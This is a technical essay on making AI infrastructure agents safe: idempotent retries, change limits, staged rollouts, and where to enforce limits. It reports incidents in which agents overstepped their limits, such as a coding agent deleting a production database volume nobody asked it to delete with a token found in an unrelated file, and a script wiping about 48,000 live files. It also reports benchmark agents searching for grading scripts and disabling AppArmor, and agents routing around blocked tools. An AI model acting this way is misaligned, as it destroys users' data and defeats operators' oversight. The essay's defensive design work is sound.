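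Li's second proof shows that keys are enough to make retries safe. If a service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats, the agent can resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer. If the original request arrives late or is delivered twice, it still carries that key, so it doesn't cause a second deployment. For a batch, the service must also resume where it stopped.

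### When a retry is justified

A retry can turn out well by luck, so counting duplicates doesn't show whether the agent had good reason to retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, propose a test of the decision itself. A retry is justified if at least one of these holds:

- The service guarantees that repeating the same operation with the same key has no further effect, and the key is still valid.
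- In every situation consistent with what the agent has seen, the first attempt has ended, had no effect and can't have one later.

An empty list of deployments fails the second condition because the command could still run later, or it could have already run and be missing from a stale read. A definite response that the request failed before it ran and won't run later meets the condition, if the service reports this reliably. In the benchmark, an unjustified retry after a "not found" result creates a duplicate in two of the three possible situations and looks like a success in the third.

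Liu and colleagues applied the rule to four simulated software tasks, such as starting a build or publishing a release. In one experiment, the model received the correct key for the original request and a statement of the service's guarantees, then had to make a single decision. Some prompts also mentioned a second key that would not protect the request, and these prompts differed only in how they described that key.

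| Description of the wrong key | GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key | Used the wrong key | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

The pattern held when Liu and colleagues tried three more phrasings of each kind. Luna used the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the wrong one was described as a kind of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the wrong one was described neutrally as a "key string". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time in the original test. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and allowed one decision each, so Luna might do better in normal use.

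Still, the model does not need to make this choice, because the harness can create one key for each intended change, store it and attach it to every attempt, replacing any key the model supplies. The harness must then recognise when a command is a retry of an earlier one, which is the same problem the five nginx restarts posed.

An attempt with an unknown outcome should still count against the agent's allowance, as it does in *KedgeFlow* (2026), a proposed control system for agents. If an agent may add two servers and the first request times out, it can add only one more, because the first server may exist.

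### A wrapper that checks before it retries

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness can at least check whether a command took effect before sending it again. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* waits briefly after an ambiguous failure, then tests whether the intended change is in place. It reports success if the change is there, resends the command if it isn't, and waits and checks again if the result is unclear.

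The test for whether a command ran has to cover the whole change. A deployment may be listed while half the servers still run the old version, so checking that it exists isn't enough. Someone has to write such a test for each type of command.

The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison favors the wrapper, because the baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

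A separate test suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. A version that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks and had duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper completed 72% and had duplicates in 28%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the test provides no evidence that adding the retry helps.

Li rebuilt the wrapper and tested it with four newer models. The wrapper raised exactly-once success from 59% to 62% for the weakest model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash. It made almost no difference to the other three, which already checked on their own.

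A more elaborate version of the wrapper made results worse for GPT-6 Sol under late execution. The model was told that the wrapper would check before any identical retry, and it then asked the human operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the wrapper's check couldn't detect a command that had not run yet. Li suggests telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without claiming to resolve the uncertainty.

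### When something else changes between check and command

Other people and programs also change the system, so the result of an agent's check can be out of date by the time its command runs. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with ShiftGuard, a benchmark covering sixteen infrastructure operations, including restarting a job, adding capacity and rolling back a release.

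An agent may read that release 18 is unhealthy and decide to return to release 17. If release 18 recovers before the command runs, the rollback is no longer wanted. If a colleague only adds a note to the release's record, the rollback is still fine. ShiftGuard pairs harmful and harmless changes like these and compares several safeguards on a real database.

| Safeguard | Unsafe changes | Harmless changes that blocked the command | Commands completed safely |
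|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then send the command separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Run only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Run only if this record has the same version number | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Run only if the stated conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

In tests that forced the system to change between the check and the write, a separate check was no better than no check. With random timing, a program that checked immediately before writing made an unsafe change at most 0.2% of the time. When the agent acted on what it had read 0.3 seconds earlier, up to 66% of its commands were unsafe, though the system was then changing hundreds of times a second. Most infrastructure changes far more slowly, but agents also take longer than 0.3 seconds to act. The median agent on the Harvard cluster left 17 seconds between commands.

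The last three safeguards work because the database tests the condition and makes the change in one step. For the rollback, the condition would be "only if release 18 is still unhealthy". Such conditions also make some retries safe without a key. For example, a command to restart a job only if its status is "failed" does nothing the second time if the first restart worked and the job hasn't failed again.

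As with keys, the software should record the version number rather than rely on the model to supply it. When the safeguard used the number the model wrote in its command, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because models sometimes wrote a number they had never been shown. When it used the number recorded as the agent read the data, no decisions led to unsafe changes.

A harness that blocks a command can prevent many retries by naming the condition that failed and giving the current value. Agents retried the unsafe command 1.6% of the time when the refusal message included these details, compared with 48.2% when it included only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data.

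Stated conditions protect only against the problems they cover. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested five hazards outside the conditions, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the safeguard let all five through every time. They mostly tested small open models, so stronger models may retry less often. The forced-timing results, however, depend on the database and would hold for any agent that sent the same commands.

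### Client tokens in a real control plane

`RunInstances`, the AWS operation that launches servers, accepts a client token of up to 64 characters. An agent that has to add one web server for ticket 4812 could run this command:

```
aws ec2 run-instances \
    --launch-template LaunchTemplateName=web-server \
    --count 1 \
    --client-token ticket-4812-add-web-server
```

If the reply never arrives, the agent runs exactly the same command again, with the same token. If AWS has already carried out a request with that token, it launches nothing and reports success. If the agent keeps the token but changes a detail, such as the number of servers, the command fails with an "IdempotentParameterMismatch" error. This stops an agent from varying the command after an apparent failure without noticing that the original worked.

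The service has to either record the token and make the change, or do neither. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the service inserts the token in the same database transaction as the change. If a second copy of the command arrives while the first is still running, it waits, then receives the first copy's result or runs in its place if the first one failed.

Client tokens have some traps for agents:

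- **Another location.** AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that a token counts only within one region, or within one zone if the request names a zone. An agent that gets a timeout in zone A and tries zone B with the same token can end up with two servers.
- **Automatic tokens.** If the caller gives no token, AWS uses a random one. For `RunTask`, which starts programs in AWS's container service, the client library also reuses that token in its own retries, according to a notice from AWS (2023). But when the model issues the command again, the library sees a new request, so the repeat gets a new token and no protection.
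- **Expiry.** A `RunTask` token lasts for 24 hours or until one hour after the task stops, whichever comes first, as AWS specifies. If the task crashes after five minutes, a retry two hours later starts another.

A key built from the current time has a similar weakness. The Verified Tool Calls wrapper calculates its key from the agent, the action, the action's contents and a time period. If the model itself repeats a command after the next period has begun, the key changes. Using a ticket number or a stored random value instead of the time period avoids this.

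An MCP tool can carry a label, `idempotentHint`, to indicate that repeating it is safe. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the label is only advisory and supplies no idempotency key. A tool that accepts a key therefore has to declare it among its own input fields. An agent can't rely on MCP's task IDs for long-running work either, because the reply that contains the ID can get lost.

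Since `SendCommand` has no token field, an engineer who wants to protect the nginx restart can put a marker into the shell command instead:

```
mkdir /var/lib/agent-ops/ticket-4812-restart && systemctl restart nginx
```

The first copy of this command creates a marker directory and then restarts nginx. Any later copy, whether from a retry, a delay or a double delivery, fails at `mkdir` because the directory already exists, so it never reaches the restart. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the restart never happens, and the agent has to check nginx's status to find out. The marker also doesn't prevent restarts by anyone who doesn't use it.

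### Describing the result instead of the action

Another remedy is to replace imperative commands, which specify an action, with declarative ones, which specify the state that should result.

| Imperative | Result if it runs twice | Declarative | Result if it runs twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a deployment of version 2.4 | Two deployments | Production should run version 2.4 | Version 2.4 |
| Add one web server | Two extra servers | There should be four web servers | Four servers |
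| Restart nginx | Two interruptions | Nginx should be running | Nginx runs, with no second interruption |

For a stopped nginx, the declarative version is `systemctl start nginx`, which does nothing if nginx is already running. It won't help if the process is running but stuck, since systemd would treat it as already started.

In Li's experiment, frontier models never duplicated an idempotent command after an ambiguous failure, but they duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-idempotent commands that they could check. An operator can therefore prevent a whole class of duplicates without idempotency keys by giving the agent a tool that sets the number of servers instead of one that adds a server. This works only if the agent requests the same number on each attempt. If the first attempt succeeds late, and the agent then reads "four servers" and asks for five, it adds an extra server, just as it would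 with the tool that adds one.

A command that runs late can cause harm even after a retry has succeeded. Suppose the agent's request to switch production to version 2.4 times out, and a retry succeeds a minute later. An engineer then finds a bug and moves production to version 2.5. If the original request then runs, it restores the faulty version. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) treats such a late overwrite as an invalid repeat of finished work, even though the service handled each request correctly. The overwrite can be prevented by having the request change production to version 2.4 only if it is still running 2.3.

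Retrying a deletion also needs care, because the retry can destroy a different resource with the same name. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes two agents working on one virtual machine. Agent A's task is to destroy it, and agent B's is to destroy it and build a replacement. B destroys it first, so A's command fails. B then builds the replacement, and A, still retrying, destroys that. If A's command had specified the original machine's unique ID instead of the name it shared with the replacement, the retry would have found nothing to delete.

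## Commands that succeed and do damage

When an agent deletes the wrong database, the control plane usually reports success. An agent has no reason to retry a command that succeeded, so the deletion uses none of the retry budget, and a circuit breaker that counts consecutive failures resets its count to zero. In at least two incidents in 2026, a single command from an agent did all the damage.

### PocketOS: one API call

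PocketOS sells booking management software to car rental companies. The fullest account of its data loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes, and hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token in an unrelated file and sent one `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

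A limit on repeated commands could not have helped, because the agent sent the command only once. The only earlier failure in Crane's account is the credential mismatch, which a breaker should ignore because it is a permission error. Even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed this one, although Crane criticises Railway for having no rate limit on destructive operations.

Written instructions not to run irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but an agent that believes it is deleting a staging volume has little reason to stop and ask.

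*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, also describes a single request. It adds that Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the API deleted them immediately. Another customer had found this out before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that customer asks for the return of a volume deleted on April 13, and an employee replies that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard.

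The two accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. Crane wrote roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest usable backup was three months old and rental companies couldn't see the bookings of customers who were arriving. Crane spent that Saturday helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab wrote later and says that Railway recovered all the data. The deletion had made the volume's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. So the lasting harm from that one request was an outage and a great deal of manual work.

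### One script and 55,550 deletions

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS because it comes from a Reddit post that had disappeared by the time TechRadar covered it in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains how the deletion happened. The developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project for testing changes. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted files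 there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old mirror.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, and that the first ten of eleven tasks had gone well. A circuit breaker would have recorded only successes up to that point. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

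The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished. If all the deletions fell within the 103 seconds, the script removed about 540 files a second. The median agent on the Harvard cluster leaves 17 seconds between commands, and at that rate the script could delete about 9,000 files in the gap. A safeguard that waits for the agent's next command would have acted too late to stop the script.

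A limit on the running script might have saved most of the project. At that speed, deleting the old mirror should take about 14 seconds, so a 30-second timeout would have stopped the script after roughly 16,000 deletions. A cap of 8,000 deletions would have stopped it after 15 seconds and saved at least 40,000 live files, though the Git history could have been among the first files deleted.

Counting the files before deleting any would have been better still. The script would have found 55,550 files, when the mirror should have held about 7,300. That total would have been a clearer warning than the list of paths, because a file reached through a junction appears to be inside the mirror. But the script would have needed a separate source for the expected number, such as a record made when the mirror was built.

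### The disputed Kiro incident

Accounts of a December 2025 interruption at AWS conflict. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false.

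These accounts conflict less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Excessive permissions explain why an agent could delete an environment, but not why it would choose to. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't address whether Kiro made that choice.

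Neither side gives the number of commands, so we can't tell whether a cap on changes could have taken effect in time. If the newspaper's description is right, the deletion presumably succeeded, and customers lost the service until the environment was rebuilt.

### Destructive shortcuts in a benchmark

News reports don't show how often agents run commands that do damage. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a coding agent on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a hung database machine or repairing a storage system. Each combination had three attempts at each task, with full administrator rights. A language model then reviewed recorded commands for dangerous actions.

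The study has logs for 515 attempts, containing 16,511 commands. The review flagged 27 of them:

| Flagged action | Commands |
|---|---|
| Looking for the tests or the grading script | 22 |
| Destructive file operations | 3 |
| Switching off a security protection | 2 |

Grok 4.5 issued one of the three destructive commands and Gemini 3.6 Flash issued the other two. As shortcuts to a repair, the agents deleted live data in Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines, and wiped a machine to make it rejoin the group after a network fault. The two commands in the last row turned off AppArmor, which restricts what programs may do, across a seven-machine cluster because one AppArmor profile was blocking the agent.

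Three in 16,511 is about one in 5,500 commands. An agent working non-stop at the median Harvard pace would issue 5,500 commands in 26 hours. The comparison is rough, and Gao and colleagues caution that their counts are not a calibrated risk rate. Some combinations had very few logs, and unflagged commands may never have been properly reviewed, so the true number could be higher.

Gao and colleagues also checked the state of the systems afterwards and found harm that was not among the 27 flags. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged SQLite database before saving its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the database. Opening the database can make SQLite discard information needed for the recovery. An agent would treat this as a read, and a cap on deletions would not count it.

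Agents in the benchmark also sometimes deleted too little. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, such as removing leftover packages or closing the incident record. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the second figure may not apply widely. Still, an operator who makes every deletion difficult will probably see more unfinished cleanup.

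### Commands, objects and damage

A change limit caps how many resources an agent may change or delete in a period, and it counts successes as well as failures. One command can change almost any number of resources, so counting commands doesn't enforce this cap, though commands are easy to count because each one passes through the harness.

| One command | What it can change |
|---|---|
| `volumeDelete` at PocketOS | One volume, with the production database on it |
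| The mirror clean-up script | 55,550 files |
| `SendCommand` aimed at a tag | Every machine with that tag, perhaps thousands |

A cap of ten destructive commands an hour would allow all three. The limit below counts objects instead.

```
limit   = 20                  # deletions per day
deleted = 0                   # start again at 0 each day

run(deletion):
    n = number of objects the deletion would remove
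    if n is unknown or deleted + n > limit:
        ask a person          # nothing is sent
    else:
        deleted = deleted + n # count first, whatever the result
        return send(deletion)
```

A deletion that times out still counts toward the limit. Unlike in the token bucket for retries, a successful deletion doesn't restore any of the allowance. An agent can't avoid the limit by splitting a large deletion into small ones, because 21 commands that each delete one server count the same as one command that deletes 21.

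*n* is hard to find when a command doesn't name its targets. If an API request names ten servers, the harness can count them, but it can't read a script and tell how many files it will delete. The agent that wrote the clean-up script evidently misjudged that number too. The operator can require a trial run that only lists the files, or have the file system or control plane count deletions as it carries them out.

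Even an accurate count of objects is a poor measure of their value. The PocketOS deletion had an *n* of 1, so the code above would have sent it. A percentage limit works better for small groups. If an agent may delete at most 10% of the production databases in a day, it can't delete a company's only production database, because that would be 100%. In a group of 1,000 servers, the same percentage allows 100 deletions a day, which may be far too many, so it makes sense to set an absolute cap as well and apply whichever limit is lower.

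These limits give people time to notice damage, but they help only if someone is checking. An agent that wrongly deletes 20 servers a day stays within its limit and deletes 140 in a week. The system should therefore alert a person well before the agent reaches its limit, particularly if an agent that normally deletes two servers a day has just deleted ten.

### Stopping a command partway through a fleet

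Tools that run one command on many machines usually have built-in limits on how many machines run it at once and how many errors are allowed. By default, AWS Run Command allows 50 machines at once and no errors. Once errors exceed the limit, it stops sending the command to more machines, but machines already running it may still finish.

Suppose an agent has to remove an old website's settings from 1,000 web servers, but a mistake in the path makes its command delete nginx's entire configuration. The script then tries to restart nginx, which fails without a configuration, and the first machine to finish reports an error. Run Command stops sending the command to more machines, but up to 50 servers already have it and go down.

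Now suppose the script leaves out the restart. Nginx holds its configuration in memory, so it keeps serving visitors. `rm` reports success, and Run Command moves on to the next machine. If each machine takes ten seconds, all 1,000 have lost their configuration after three minutes and 20 seconds, with no errors. The fault appears when somebody next restarts nginx, perhaps weeks later.

Ansible, a widely used tool for configuring groups of machines, has similar controls with different rules. An operator sets the batch size with `serial` and the tolerated share of failures with `max_fail_percentage`. Ansible stops only when the share of failures exceeds the limit, so with batches of 50 and a limit of 10%, it continues after five failures and stops after a sixth. By default, Ansible has no such limit, so it drops any machine that fails and continues with the rest.

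Ansible also normally finishes each step on the whole batch before it starts the next. If the operator sets no batch size, all 1,000 machines form one batch, and they all lose their configuration before the first restart can fail.

A staged rollout starts small and grows. AWS's *Control automations at scale* describes this for Automation, a related service for multi-step procedures. Automation runs the procedure on one resource, waits for that run to finish, and then runs it on two more. The table compares how many of the 1,000 machines each method would damage.

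| Method | If every damaged machine reports an error | If every machine reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Run Command, 50 at a time, no errors allowed | Up to 50 | 1,000 |
| Run Command, 50 at a time, 10% errors allowed | Up to 150 | 1,000 |
| Automation, starting with one, no errors allowed | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ansible, batches of 50, no errors allowed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ansible, no batches | 1,000 | 1,000 |

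The 150 in the second row is the 100 errors the operator chose to tolerate plus the 50 machines at work when the next error arrives.

Real damage often falls between the two columns, with some machines reporting an error and others not. If Run Command works on 50 machines at a time and allows *m* errors, and each damaged machine independently reports an error with probability *q*, the average number of machines it damages is about

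49 + (*m* + 1) / *q*

up to the size of the fleet. With no errors allowed, that is 59 machines if one in ten reports an error, and 149 if one in a hundred does.

The operator can raise *q* by making the command test its own result. For example, `nginx -t` checks whether the nginx configuration is valid. If the script ends with that check, a machine with no configuration reports an error even though nginx is still running, and the number of damaged machines falls from 1,000 to 50. If the rollout also starts with one machine, it falls to one.

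Some damage takes longer to show. Suppose a rollout covers 1 machine, then 10, then 100, then the other 889, with a ten-minute wait and a health check between stages. If a fault slows machines down after five minutes, the first health check catches it and only one machine is affected. If the slowdown takes an hour to appear, every health check passes and the rollout reaches all 1,000 machines after half an hour. Each wait has to be longer than the expected kinds of damage take to appear, which could be a day for a slow memory leak.

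Agents can also undo these protections without meaning to. In Run Command, both limits are optional settings in the request, so the agent that writes the request can raise them. The error count also restarts with each command. If an agent sees that its command failed and sends it again to the remaining 950 machines, it can damage another 50. An operator who relies on the fleet tool's error limit therefore still has to recognise retries and stop them.

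### Automation that removes too much

AWS's October 2025 outage began with a deletion that succeeded, and retries later overwhelmed the system that manages AWS's servers. No AI agent was involved. According to AWS, one program writes plans that list the network addresses behind its DynamoDB database service, and three independent copies of another program apply them.

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
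2. Meanwhile, a second copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The first copy finally applied its old plan over the new one. Its check had passed, but was by then out of date.
4. The second copy ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

The clean-up deleted one plan, which removed every address for the service in the region at 11:48 PM. It also left the records in a state that the automation couldn't repair, so people had to fix them by hand. Any reasonable cap on deleted objects would have allowed this single deletion, but a rule against removing a service's last working address would have blocked it. AWS said it would fix the timing error and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

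AWS announced a change limit for a different part of the same outage. Its network load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, take a server out of use when it fails a health check. That morning they checked new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Some applications no longer had enough servers to carry their traffic. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the failover, which returned the healthy servers to service.

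AWS said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. It gave no figure for the limit. A failure counter on the removals would not have helped, because the load balancers were successfully removing working servers that had failed health checks. A limit also keeps some dead servers in use for longer after a real failure.

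Kubernetes has a similar limit. When a machine stops responding, a component called the node controller evicts the programs assigned to it so that they can start elsewhere. By default, it evicts from at most one machine every ten seconds in each zone. If at least 55% of a zone's machines look unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in every zone looks unhealthy, it treats this as a failure of its own connection and evicts nothing.

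At one machine every ten seconds, the controller would take 2 hours and 47 minutes to get through 1,000 machines, compared with three minutes in the Run Command example. An engineer who responded to an alert within ten minutes would find about 60 machines affected.

An agent should slow down as more machines appear to be broken. If it concludes that 600 of 1,000 servers need replacing, it has probably misread something or lost its connection, and the harness should make it stop and ask.

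### Delaying a deletion or asking first

A rate limit has to let the first command through, or the agent couldn't do any work. When that command can do all the damage, an operator needs either a way to reverse it or a check that can block it before it runs.

Railway added a delay after the PocketOS incident. *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volume deletions through the API now take 48 hours to become final, as they already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. Otherwise, a customer could restore an old volume but lose its history. A delay works however many volumes are deleted, even if nothing reports an error. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample.

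A delayed deletion protects the data but doesn't keep the service running, so the service may still go down as soon as the agent deletes its volume. The delay also covers only the operation that the provider has applied it to. If an agent deletes the tables inside a database or overwrites the files on a volume, there is no volume deletion to cancel, and recovery requires a backup or snapshot that the agent can't reach.

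A delay also doesn't help if nobody notices the damage in time. The servers that silently lost their nginx configuration might run normally for weeks. A 48-hour delay is too short for data that people rarely use, such as yearly accounts.

An operator can also build a delay into ordinary file work. The agent could have renamed the old mirror instead of deleting it, which would have moved the 614 junctions without following them, then built the new mirror and left the old one for a person to delete later. The main drawback is the extra disk space, which would probably have been small for 7,332 files.

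Some actions do immediate harm that can't be undone by restoring the system. Stopping a production server interrupts its users even if someone restarts it later, and deleting an environment to rebuild it causes an outage even if every file survives. The operator has to require approval before such commands run. Permanent deletions that can't wait also need prior approval, for example when a disk is full or a customer has a legal right to immediate erasure.

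Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access after the December interruption. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company also said that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. If the Financial Times was right that engineers let the agent work without intervention, that request gave little protection. An engineer can skip a prompt on their own screen more easily than a required review by a second person.

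Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests requiring someone to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Requiring the name wouldn't stop an agent, because it can supply a name as easily as it can send a request. Requiring approval through a message to someone's phone would stop it, provided the agent has no access to that phone.

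The reviewer also needs to know what the command will do. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string that began "3d2c42fb", and a tired engineer who thought the agent was working in staging might have approved it. A request that read "Delete the volume that holds the production database; this cannot be undone" would have been much harder to approve by mistake. The mirror script is a harder case, because the developer had asked for the mirror to be rebuilt and would probably have agreed to delete the old copy. Only the number of files, 55,550 instead of about 7,300, would have revealed the problem.

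People who get dozens of approval requests a day tend to stop reading them. An operator can keep the number down by letting agents make reversible changes within a change limit, delaying deletions where the system allows it, and asking a person only about actions that can't be undone. This only works if the operator knows in advance which actions are reversible. PocketOS could easily have got this wrong, because the same deletion was reversible in Railway's dashboard and permanent through its API.

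## Where the limit must sit to stop a command

A limit can stop only the commands that pass through it. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a tool called `restart_service`, with a circuit breaker that opens after three failures. The tool restarts nginx on web-1 and then checks its health, but the health check uses the wrong port. Every restart works and interrupts visitors, but the tool reports it as a failure.

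The breaker opens after the third attempt. But the agent can still restart nginx through its shell on web-1, which has administrator rights, or with its cloud credential, a secret that lets its holder make AWS API calls.

| How the agent restarts nginx | Path the command takes |
|---|---|
| `restart_service` | Harness, tool gateway, client library, control plane, SSM Agent, systemd |
| `aws ssm send-command` in the shell | Harness, client library, control plane, SSM Agent, systemd |
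| `systemctl restart nginx` in the shell | Harness, systemd |

A tool gateway is a server that sits between agents and remote tools and can refuse a call. The two shell commands bypass both the gateway and the breaker, so the breaker would record three failures and no further attempts while nginx kept restarting. When agents meet a restriction, they sometimes look for another way to finish the task.

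### Seven places for a limit

| Place | What a limit there can take into account | Restarts that never pass through it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the model remembers to count | All of them, since the prompt enforces nothing | Anyone who can add text to the conversation |
| Harness | Every tool call and the conversation around it | Repeats inside a script; restarts by other agents or people | Whoever runs the harness, and the agent if it can edit the settings |
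| Client library | API calls from one program | `systemctl` in the shell; calls from other programs | Whoever writes the program, including the agent |
| Tool gateway | Calls to remote tools, with their arguments | Both shell commands | The team that runs the gateway |
| Credential | The type and target of each API call | `systemctl` in the shell; calls with another credential | Administrators of the cloud account |
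| Control-plane API | Every API call on the account | `systemctl` in the shell | The cloud provider, and the customer for some settings |
| Target machine | Every restart of nginx on web-1 | Restarts on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on web-1 |

A limit written in the prompt, such as "never restart a service more than three times", is the weakest option because only the model counts the restarts. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that a model can bypass such instructions if it makes something up or reads malicious text planted in a tool's output.

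The harness is the best place to work out what a command is for, because it holds the whole conversation. But if it reads its limits from a file that the agent's shell can edit, the agent can raise them.

A credential that restricts the agent to `SendCommand` on web-1 can't also limit it to three uses, because AWS checks each request against the permissions separately. The control plane limits how fast customers can send requests, mainly to protect the provider's systems, but an agent that restarts nginx every 17 seconds stays far below those limits.

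All three kinds of restart go through systemd, so a limit there would cover them all. By default, systemd won't start a service more than five times in ten seconds, a limit that an agent working at the median Harvard pace would never reach. An operator could tighten the limit, but systemd stops the old process before checking it, so a blocked restart leaves nginx down. The limit also applies to an engineer trying to fix the problem, and anyone with administrator rights can reset the count. For a cloud database, the control plane is the last place to block a deletion.

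No single place handles the example well, but two of them work together. A credential can't count restarts, but it can force them through a gateway that does. The operator needs three changes:

1. Give the cloud credential to the tool behind the gateway and remove it from the agent's shell.
2. Run the shell under an account without administrator rights. The agent can still read logs, but the machine refuses its restarts.
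3. Make `restart_service` accept only the names of a machine and a service. If it accepted any command or script, it would amount to another shell.

Every restart the agent can request then passes through the breaker. The operator can test this by opening the breaker manually and trying each kind of restart from the agent's account. A forgotten credential would still let the agent bypass the breaker. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its API token in an unrelated file.

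### Refusing a command and recording it

A breaker refuses a command before it runs. A dashboard, log or bill records the command afterwards, and someone then has to notice the record and act on it. By then the damage is roughly

damage = damage rate × (detection time + response time)

In the example, an agent at the median pace causes 3.53 restarts a minute, and a script that restarts nginx once a second causes 60. The table assumes that an engineer needs ten minutes to respond after noticing.

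| Safeguard | Time to notice | Restarts by the agent | Restarts by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker that refuses after three | None needed | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic alert | 2 min | 42 | 720 |
| Dashboard that someone checks every hour | Up to 60 min | Up to 247 | Up to 4,200 |
| Bill that arrives the next day | 24 h | About 5,100 | 87,000 |

Only the breaker gives the same result at both the agent's speed and the script's. Better detection is of limited help, because even an instant alert would allow 35 restarts by the agent, or 600 by the script, during the ten-minute response.

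Whether a rule stops a command can depend on a setting. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, describes two modes. ENFORCE rejects requests that break a rule, while LOG_ONLY lets them through and logs them. AWS sensibly suggests testing rules in LOG_ONLY first, but if nobody switches to ENFORCE afterwards, those requests will still go through, and the operator may mistake the log for a limit.

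### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a monitor that couldn't stop automated actions comes from the stock market and involved no AI agent. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made trades that cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what the stock market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found when it investigated.

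Knight used a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Over several days Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to stop once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and nobody had retested the function.

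So the server kept sending orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as complete, but the router never received this information. An agent can fail in much the same way when it repeats a command because it can't tell that the first one worked.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. These orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per customer order. The trades left Knight with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold but didn't own.

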